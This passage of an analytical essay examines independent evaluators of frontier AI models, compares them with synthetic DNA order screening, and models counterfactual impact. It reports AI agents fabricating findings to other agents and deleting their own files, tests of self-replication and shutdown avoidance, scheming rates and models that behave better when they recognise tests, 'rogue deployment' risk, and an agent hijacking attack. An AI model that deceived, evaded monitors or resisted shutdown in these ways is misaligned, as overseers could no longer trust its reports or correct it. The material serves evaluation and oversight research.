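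The 2024 talks support the second group. According to the Los Angeles Times, they failed over distrust and export controls, with no sign that better verification would have saved them. But the United States changed its mind in 2026 within weeks, which is too little time to develop a FlexHEG.

As a made-up example, suppose there is a 20% chance that both governments want an agreement before the most dangerous systems arrive. If they do, the agreement has a 50% chance of working with tested tools and a 25% chance with inspectors alone. Preparing the tools then raises the overall chance of a working agreement from 5% to 10%. If having the tools also makes governments more willing to agree, so that the 20% becomes 30%, the overall chance rises to 15%. Someone who thinks inspectors alone would do nearly as well, or that the 20% is really 2%, will value the tools much less and may prefer to spend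 the money on persuading governments.

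## Worked case: independent evaluators of frontier AI models

Governments that agree to limit dangerous AI models need somebody to tell them which models are dangerous. The developer knows its model best, but a bad test result could stop it from launching a product. A plan for a safe AI transition therefore needs someone other than the developer who can judge whether a model is dangerous. In 2022 almost nobody was working on this. By late 2026 the field had several organisations and plenty of money, but evaluators still saw mostly what developers agreed to show them.

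### Making it someone's job

Beth Barnes started a project called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center in 2022. She reasoned backward from the release of a catastrophic AI system. A company that releases one probably either believes wrongly that it is safe, or knows that it is risky but expects a competitor to release something just as dangerous. Good tests would prevent the mistake in the first case. They would also help in the second, because companies could agree in advance on safeguards that certain test results would trigger, and each would then worry less about being undercut. Barnes thought somebody should examine each new model, work out how it might cause a catastrophe and look for early warnings, and her team took on that job because nobody had it.

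She hoped to write detailed standards, persuade a few willing companies to adopt them, and then offer governments the finished standards to make compulsory. She thought this might give the world about an extra year at a point when models were very capable.

The team first tested whether a model could copy itself to a new server, acquire money and avoid being shut down, since many disaster scenarios include that stage. They wrote a small program that let a model run commands on a computer and delegate subtasks to copies of itself. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did not come close to succeeding. In one run, a copy searched a file, found nothing, and reported made-up findings to the copy that had delegated the task. The model also tended to delete the files it was running on.

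Barnes was open about the test's weaknesses. It would miss a model that could help design a biological weapon but couldn't manage a server. Testers couldn't let a model commit real fraud, so people had to play the victims and judge whether the model had succeeded, which made the test expensive and its results partly subjective. She wasn't very worried about the expense, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford a few per cent more for checking.

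ARC Evals tried the test on early versions of GPT-4 and found them ineffective at replicating themselves. But OpenAI hadn't let the team fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), and the released version had improvements the team never tested. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and twelve tasks, of which the team's AI agents could complete only the easiest. In December 2023, ARC Evals became an independent non-profit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

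By then, many people in AI safety believed that METR was already overseeing the leading developers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and couldn't expect its findings to influence a release. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, from the blog AI Lab Watch, added that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. This fits the dates in METR's *Evaluation reports*, where the entry after GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 is GPT-4o in August 2024. A map-maker who listed METR as the owner of this requirement in early 2024 would have named an organization that denied having that role.

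### The organisations that followed

METR has since grown considerably. Its website lists 27 technical staff and six operations staff, as well as leaders and a policy team. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. At the illustrative $500,000 a year per researcher, that would pay for about 70 people for two years.

Marius Hobbhahn's Apollo Research began in 2023 with philanthropic money and specialises in tests for scheming. McAleese's 2025 count gave it 19 people.

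The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce it had promised £100 million, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The Associated Press's comparison with CAISI implies that the institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, and McAleese counted 50 people there. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that in October 2025 the institute hired Adam Beaumont, formerly AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director.

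The United States founded a similar institute, now called CAISI, in 2023. It has little money, but its testers have found serious flaws. In 2025 they found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. At first they thought attackers couldn't exploit these vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent could reach.

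Private companies test models too. Irregular, founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, specialises in cybersecurity and announced $80 million of investment in 2025. Scale AI became the US institute's first outside evaluator. The company's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues, perhaps rightly, that private testing saves governments from building expensive facilities. However, Meta, which develops frontier models, bought nearly half of Scale in 2025, so Scale is no longer a good example of an independent evaluator.

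Most of these organisations began by testing models. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, thought the field lacked a profession that audits the companies. He co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. By then it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). The full $13 million would come to about $460,000 per person per year. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage names a team of seven, including himself.

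AVERI plans a few pilot audits but doesn't want to become the industry's auditor. It expects accounting firms, testing companies and start-ups to do most of the auditing, while it concentrates on standards, tools and incentives for companies to accept audits. A paper published with AVERI's launch proposes four levels of assurance. Level 1 is similar to the limited outside testing that developers already pay for, and Level 4 would be strong enough to support a treaty. There is already a first standard, AEF-1, which covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that METR staff contributed to it. Brundage considers it a "bronze standard" and wants something more demanding.

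### Testing, auditing and investigating

Evaluators do three different jobs. They test a model to find out what it can do or how it tends to behave. They audit a company by comparing its safety practices with its own claims and with a standard. They investigate an incident to work out why a system did something its developer didn't intend, and whether it is likely to happen again.

| Work | Access it needs | Examples of what evaluators now get |
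|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The final version, a version without safety filters, permission to fine-tune, the model's full written reasoning | METR has tested the best internal models of four developers and seen their raw reasoning |
| Auditing a company | Internal documents, training details, monitoring systems, private conversations with staff | Six METR employees work inside Anthropic; OpenAI allows narrower, temporary projects |
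| Investigating an incident | Transcripts of what the system did, records of its training, interviews with staff | METR and Redwood Research studied OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face; METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents |

Testers need more access than ordinary users because users may later find ways around the safeguards. If testers can't get dangerous help from a model without filters, users probably can't either. To assess the danger from stolen weights, testers should be able to do anything a thief could, including fine-tuning the model.

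A company whose model tests well may still be careless. It may use a more dangerous model internally for months before release, or fail to read the alerts from its own monitors. AVERI therefore wants auditors to examine whole organisations instead of individual models, as Brundage explained to Lawfare (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*).

METR has begun to do some of this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also supplied private information, such as how they used the models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. A tester with access only to public models couldn't have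 established that.

METR also reviews Anthropic's own risk reports. For the February 2026 report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways its updated review anticipated, so the review probably had some effect. But METR was still checking an argument that Anthropic chose to make, whereas an auditor with wider access could look for problems that Anthropic left out.

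### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge in response.

Anthropic first named Accenture, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

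METR is a much stronger choice. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biosecurity, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
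- The second tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval. Anthropic can remove certain details, but the evaluators may dispute the removals in public.
- METR is the only member of the third tier, which adds employee-level access to similar publication rights.

Even METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. Its agreement with METR meets most of these conditions. Withholding architecture details may matter, because a new design could make a model harder to monitor, for instance by moving its reasoning out of readable text. Still, Anthropic has carried out the main part of its promise.

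OpenAI has so far done much less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four evaluators:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR proposed |
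| Transluce | Check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These are useful projects with capable organisations. But Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Zvi rightly concludes that these arrangements fall well short of employee-level access. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still keep Altman's promise.

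A dispute over three dismissals makes that harder to believe. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni later recalled seeing evaluators bargain for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised, and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He may resent his dismissal, but the published terms are consistent with his account. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell evaluators less.

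### From promises to duties

At the White House on 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed a voluntary accord that called for independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is a fair claim, but the accord is easy to satisfy. It left open how much evaluators should see, who should pay them and whom they should report to.

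State law could make audits compulsory. Illinois adopted an audit law in 2026. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed that auditors enrol with the state and that the public have a way to report their misconduct. If a state required audits without any check on auditors, many auditors could end up selling favourable opinions.

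In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office can demand access to models. Under the code of practice for AI developers, companies whose models may pose systemic risks should also give external evaluators free access for testing. Access therefore depends less on the companies' goodwill, but someone still has to pay the evaluators' salaries.

### Can evaluators be independent?

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can choose a different evaluator next time. The evaluator knows this and may soften its reports without being asked. METR lists 13 sets of model evaluations from March 2023 to November 2025, and ten were partnerships with developers. The other three covered Chinese models whose developers had published the weights, so METR didn't need permission. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic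 became more flexible as talks continued.

Money creates the same pressure. METR accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a large amount of free computing on the companies' models. AVERI has accepted donations from non-executive employees of these companies, and several developers have offered it free use of their models. It says no donor provides most of its funding. Goodfire is more exposed to this pressure. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Zvi thinks Goodfire's new project looks a lot like contract work.

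One remedy is to publish the terms. METR can say publicly that it thinks an Anthropic redaction is unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is better than the arrangement METR and Redwood accepted in July and August, when each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary with redactions the evaluators couldn't independently disclose.

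Brundage has suggested a more thorough remedy, an oversight body modelled on the American one that inspects the auditors of public companies. The new body would pay well enough to attract specialists, answer to the public, and be able to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Congress created the American body after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, including the one at Enron, whose auditor also earned large consulting fees from the company. If the new body also assigned auditors and collected their fees from developers, a developer could no longer punish a critical auditor by replacing it.

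Developers reasonably worry that evaluators will leak secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by code name. METR (2026) also disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The attacks suggest that evaluators will need much better security as their access grows, and small non-profits may struggle to pay for it.

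### Too little time and too few people

The security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get bigger teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

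Evaluators can miss rare behaviour if they check too few tasks. Suppose an AI agent does something seriously wrong once in every 10,000 tasks, at random. Evaluators who check 1,000 tasks have about a 10% chance of seeing it. They would need to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A developer whose agents do a million tasks a week would have about a hundred such cases every week.

AI systems can do much of the reading, and evaluators can concentrate on the most suspicious records, so six people may achieve more than Krell expects. But evaluators who rely on the developer's model to find misbehaviour can't be sure that it would report what it finds. Longer engagements also help because the same people learn where to look, which gives Anthropic's arrangement an advantage over six-week projects at OpenAI.

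### Models that recognise tests

A model that knows it is in a test may behave better than usual. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI and Apollo measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. After they trained the models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting, the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that models may have become better at recognising tests, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

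Suppose the retrained o3 recognised nine tests in ten and always behaved well in those. To produce a measured rate of 0.4%, it would have to misbehave in 4% of the situations it didn't recognise, ten times the headline figure. (The nine in ten is invented, and nobody knows the right number.)

In 2023, Barnes offered a partial answer to the problem of models that hide their abilities. If evaluators train a model directly on a dangerous task, it will probably get better at the task unless it is capable enough to resist the training. Evaluators need permission to fine-tune the model, which OpenAI refused for GPT-4. The method also works better for abilities than for intentions, since training a model to misbehave doesn't show whether it would have done so unprompted.

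Evaluators can also study a model's ordinary work, when there are fewer signs that it is being tested. Apollo's project at OpenAI includes a search for models' attempts to undermine safeguards during internal use. Only evaluators inside the company can get this kind of evidence, which is probably the best argument for embedding them.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

None of these evaluators can stop a release. A favourable report may do harm if it makes officials feel someone has the problem under control, as the confusion about METR's early work did.

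METR's own template for a company safety policy, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, gives outsiders much more power. A developer could develop a model only as far as allowed by a safety case that both an internal committee and a third party had approved, and an external organisation would audit the company's compliance every year. The template is for developers behind the frontier, but the approval rule makes even more sense for those at the frontier. As of late 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its embedded evaluators such a veto.

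Defenders of evaluation reply that findings can matter even if evaluators have no veto. Brundage expects pressure from business customers, investors who fear lawsuits, and insurers who may refuse to cover an unaudited company. One insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, is already writing standards and has given money to AVERI. This pressure is likely to work best on faults that could cost a customer or an insurer money, and is much weaker against a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure.

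A requirement map should therefore list "find out whether a model is dangerous" and "stop a dangerous model" in separate rows. METR, Apollo and the British institute partly own the first. For the second, the European Commission can restrict a model in its own market, but no evaluator in the United States, where most of the leading developers are, has the authority to block a model's release.

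## Comparison case: screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, and the company makes the molecules and ships them. Almost all customers have ordinary reasons, but somebody could try to buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Any plan to prevent engineered pandemics therefore needs companies to check what each customer orders and who the customer is. Experts identified this requirement about twenty years ago, and part of the industry took it on voluntarily. The case is old enough to show what can happen in the decades after a step gets its first owners.

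### The two checks

In sequence screening, software compares an order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and an expert reviews any worrying match. Customer screening checks whether the buyer is real, belongs to a real institution and has a legitimate use for the order. A company needs both because a vaccine laboratory may have good reasons to buy a sequence that the company should not sell to an unverified buyer.

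IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) argues that DNA orders are the best place to stop an attacker, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA. Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity funder whose staff wrote the paper, examined more than 200 other possible points of control and found none as promising. Unlike an order for pipettes, a DNA sequence can hint at what the buyer intends. The market is also fairly small. Roughly 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, about 33% of them in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU.

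### How the step found owners

In 2002, scientists in New York built infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and one of them called the work a warning. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces what followed. In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that companies screen every order and that a central clearinghouse follow up on suspicious ones. In 2006, a Guardian reporter bought a small fragment of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, and found that many companies didn't screen consistently.

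Seven companies formed a consortium that summer. They wanted to harmonise their checks and to get sensible regulation before a disaster led to worse regulation. They agreed a procedure with the FBI for reporting suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

The industry nearly adopted a weaker standard in 2009. A group of German companies had drafted a code that required human experts to review matches. Two of the largest manufacturers then proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check against a preselected list of worrying sequences that they would keep up to date. Critics said this was less effective than what many companies already did, and the two manufacturers withdrew the proposal within months. In November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol kept the expert review. Members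 also agreed to check customers, refuse or report suspicious orders, and keep records for eight years.

The US government published draft guidance eight days later and a final version in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary, although an official advisory board had recommended in 2006 that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen. The officials who took up the board's report preferred guidance because they could update it easily and would not have to build a regulator. The government therefore helped define the screening step but made no one responsible for enforcing it.

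Other groups later took on narrower parts of the work:

- **SecureDNA**, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, offers free screening software. It compares orders with a database of hazards while both are encrypted, which protects customers' trade secrets and stops anyone from using the database as a guide to dangerous sequences.
- **IBBIS**, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, launched in 2024. It grew out of work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that had called for a common screening tool in 2020 with the World Economic Forum. IBBIS provides that tool free, as open-source software.
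- **The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium**, also from 2024, has categorised more than 1.1 million sequences to help companies agree on what to flag.

Even with these additions, IFP counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. They work at Sentinel and are recruiting for the job, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, but few people are better placed to know about it.

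### Why some companies don't screen

No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, so a company can reasonably think its own risk is small. If a disaster happened, investigators might never trace the DNA to its maker. The company pays for screening, but most of the benefit goes to the public.

Most of the cost of screening comes from checking customers. One study cited by IFP put this at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical gene-length order costs $70–210, so the human check would cost 7–20% of the price of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. Screening also delays some orders and loses others. Gammack, an executive at a company that screens, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that competitors who skip screening may win the sale. He wants the government to regulate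 his industry. That doesn't make him wrong about the problem, but he would benefit from regulation because his competitors would have to pay for the same checks.

### How well screening works

There seems to be no reliable public estimate of how much of the market is screened. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, say that major providers commonly screened orders by 2024, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. Any future estimate should state whether it counts orders or companies. If a few large companies fill most orders, most orders could be screened even if most companies screen nothing, and an attacker can choose a company that doesn't screen.

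Researchers have also tested the system by placing orders. In a study released in May 2024, 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA that could have contributed to recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the companies were IGSC members. The IGSC called the study misleading because the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and said its members had screened them correctly. A well-known laboratory should pass a customer check more easily than a stranger, so the result doesn't show that 36 of the companies would sell to a terrorist. According to IFP, three unpublished studies, one of which Sentinel's staff worked on, also found screening inadequate. Their authors kept them private to avoid exposing weaknesses, so outsiders can't check them.

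Another study, published in Science in October 2025, tested the software itself. A team from Microsoft, IBBIS, DNA manufacturers and other companies used AI protein-design tools to rework sequences of concern, and some screening tools failed to recognise the reworked versions. The team then helped develop a patch. Epstein and colleagues report that, in a second attempt, the software flagged all but 3% of the malicious sequences.

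That result is less alarming than it sounds, because a reworked sequence may not work. Researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, and these didn't reliably keep their function. But the design tools dated from about 2023, and newer ones are probably better. The patch also protects only the companies that install it.

### How much coverage is enough

Sentinel wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. In its model, patchy screening has almost no benefit, but the benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50–60%.

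A much simpler model gives a similar pattern. Suppose a malicious buyer picks companies at random, a share *c* of them screen, and screening catches a bad order with probability *e*. One order then gets through with probability *s* = 1 − *ce*. If each refusal ends the whole attempt with probability *q*, because the buyer gives up or the police step in, the chance that the buyer eventually succeeds is

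*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

With *e* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5 (both invented), this gives:

| Companies that screen | One order gets through | Buyer eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |

The last 30 percentage points of coverage help more than the previous 30. The value of *q* matters just as much. If refusals had no consequences, *q* would be zero and a persistent buyer would always succeed eventually, so companies have to report suspicious orders as well as refuse them.

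Another assumption of the model is that the buyer can't tell which companies screen. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that a single underregulated supplier can become a loophole for everyone. IFP replies that uncertainty deters people, and gives the example of LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had it. The comparison is only partly reassuring because a pandemic, unlike a car theft, can't be reversed. Uncertainty is also hard to preserve if honest researchers must buy from approved companies, because they need to know which companies are approved.

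### From guidance to law

*Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, said that voluntary guidance might be inadequate and that Congress should "designate an entity" to secure gene synthesis. So after two decades, the screening step still had no owner with authority over the whole market.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which also set reporting thresholds for compute, led to a 2024 framework that OSTP, the White House science office, presented as a way to manage AI's risks in biology. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened orders, though the companies only had to declare that they did. The requirement was due to begin on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework by August. The replacement came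 on 5 November 2026, and in the meantime researchers were unsure which rules applied.

The new policy is much stronger. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must use software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers itself. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Benchtop synthesizers must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised.

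It has two large weaknesses. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a company that sells only to them need not screen. And NIST's duties depend on funding that it may not get, without which it would own them in name only. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification, but pointed out that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time.

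Congress could close the first gap. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require all providers to screen, and the House has a narrower bill. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Neither bill had passed by mid-November.

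| Place | Measure | Who must screen | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | In full force from October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | All providers | Before Congress |
| United Kingdom | Guidance from October 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | The government has made mandatory screening a priority |
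| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with audits and fines of up to 5% of global revenue | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private companies too | Stalled over its rules on genetic modification |
| China | No national policy | Nobody, though some large companies belong to the IGSC | No change announced |

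Laws in the United States and the EU would directly cover only about 36% of gene-length providers. Adding China would raise that to 69%, which is still below Sentinel's target. But one country's rules can affect companies elsewhere. At least one German provider adopted better software because its customers wanted to stay eligible for American grants. Mehta and Hopkins think US requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders.

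A British analysis estimated that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year. That implies a cost of about £60 million a year. The benefit depends on how likely engineered pandemics are and how many of them screening would prevent, and nobody knows either well.

### What carries over to AI

The DNA industry has roughly followed the path that Beth Barnes hoped for in AI, from voluntary standards to compulsory ones. The IGSC's protocol showed that screening was practical, and free software has weakened the argument that screening costs too much. But an American policy with penalties came seventeen years after the protocol, which may be longer than AI safety has, and even that policy leaves out private buyers.

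A step that is only partly covered can also look fully covered. A 2015 report found that compliance with the voluntary guidance was pervasive, so someone mapping the steps might have marked this one "owned". The government made no concerted effort to review its guidance until 2018 and then let the review lapse for two years, so this case gives little support for waiting until institutions act unprompted.

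The cost disadvantage also applies to AI, where it is probably much worse. A DNA company that screens pays for some staff time and loses a few sales, while a frontier developer that delays a model could lose months to its competitors. Voluntary screening left gaps even when the check cost $14, so voluntary action is unlikely to be enough when a developer risks losing its lead.

DNA screening had advantages that many AI requirements lack. Governments already had lists of regulated pathogens when companies started screening, so companies could check orders against them. Experts still disagree about which other sequences belong on the list, but nobody has even a rough equivalent for the ways an AI system might be misaligned. Checking a DNA sequence also doesn't change it, whereas a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. DNA companies mostly check other people, while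 an AI evaluator has to check the developer that gives it access and perhaps pays it.

The size of the market is a less clear-cut difference. There are far fewer frontier developers than DNA companies, which should make it easier to apply rules to the training of the most capable models. But somebody who wants more DNA usually has to place another order, which a company can refuse, while people can keep running a model with public weights without asking the developer again.

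Benchtop synthesizers could make DNA more like AI in this respect, because their owners don't have to send each order to a company. Relatively few laboratories have these machines today, and IFP argues that building screening into new ones would be far easier than retrofitting thousands later. The November policy requires built-in screening on machines bought with federal research money, but somebody still has to work with the manufacturers to add it.

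## Judging whether someone else would have filled the gap

The companies that agreed in 2006 to screen DNA orders may have been only a few years ahead of everyone else. A newspaper had just embarrassed the industry, so a government or another group of companies might soon have acted. In that case, screening would have happened without the companies' agreement, but it would have started later.

Hundreds of well-paid people may be working on a gap from a requirement map by the time it matters. Anyone who starts on it early therefore needs to estimate their counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if they work on it and what would happen if they didn't.

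MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, in a report for the Global Priorities Institute, split this kind of judgement into three parts: how much value a state of affairs adds per year, how long it lasts, and how far it depends on one agent's choice. They call the last part contingency. Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, explains it as whether the state of affairs would eventually have come about anyway. Most requirements for a safe AI transition probably have low contingency, because somebody would eventually work on them. People who work on them early usually deserve credit for getting the work done sooner, which is valuable if it would otherwise have been done too late.

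### A model of bringing work forward

Suppose a large institution would take on a gap in year *T* without any early work, and early work makes it start in year *T* − *d* instead. The gain is then *d* extra years of the large effort, plus the value of any lasting change in the effort's direction.

For example, five people start work on a problem at the beginning of 2026. Without them, a government would launch a programme with 100 staff in 2032. Their designs and the people they train allow it to launch in 2029 instead, when the five move on to something else. (All of these numbers are invented.)

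| What happens | Useful person-years by the start of 2040 |
|---|---|
| No early team | 800 |
| Early team, programme starts in 2029 | 1,115 |
| The same, and the team's choices make the programme 10% more useful | 1,225 |
| The same, but the team's choices make the programme 30% less useful | 785 |

The team can claim credit for 315 of the 1,115 person-years, 15 from its own work and 300 from the programme's earlier start. The direction the team sets also matters a great deal because it affects every later year. If the team's choices make the programme 30% less useful, the world would have been slightly better off waiting for the later start.

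Extra person-years also help only if they come in time. If the programme needs six years to meet the requirement, it finishes in 2035 with the early team and in 2038 without it. The team therefore affects whether the requirement is met in time only if dangerous systems arrive in 2035, 2036 or 2037. Before 2035 the programme is unfinished either way, and from 2038 it is finished either way. Someone who gives each of those three years a 5% chance should estimate that the team raises the chance of being ready by 15 percentage points.

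The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity that campaigns against lead paint, used a similar model for its work in Malawi. The country had limits on lead in paint, but nobody enforced them because officials didn't know that local paint contained lead. LEEP tested the paint and showed the results to the Malawi Bureau of Standards, which began monitoring within months. LEEP assumed that without its work, enforcement would have started after nine years instead of one, and called this "a guess".

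It then tested other guesses. An eight-year head start gave a cost of $8 for roughly one year of healthy life saved, although the summary of the same analysis gives $12. A four-year head start raised the $8 to $12, and a twelve-year one lowered it to $7. LEEP therefore looks like good value whichever guess is used. Lead paint harms children every year, so each year gained is worth something, but in AI safety a three-year head start could be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on when the danger arrives.

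LEEP did not account for what its founders and donors would otherwise have done with their time and money. It acknowledges that its newer model, which covers 13 countries and estimates the cost at $4.49, has the same limitation. Someone who leaves useful work to fill a gap should subtract the value of that work from the gain.

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote for the Global Priorities Project that some work may be better delayed because people are "nearsighted" about the distant future. Early research may address the wrong problem, or one that mainstream researchers would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Building up a movement or correcting its course could be worth ten times as much, because the benefits grow or last.

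Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Waiting is much harder to justify if AI could automate research within a year or two. He also noted that some work has to be done in sequence, as a builder must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Hiring more people later can't fully make up for starting that kind of work late.

### Timing, lineage and motive

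Nobody can rerun history without the early workers, but three kinds of evidence help to estimate *d*.

Timing is the interval between people first naming a problem and large institutions starting to work on it. A long interval suggests that the institutions were not about to act on their own. A short interval is harder to interpret, because the early workers may have prompted the institutions or may just have started shortly before them. If an outside event, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, explains when the institutions started, it is more likely that they would have acted anyway.

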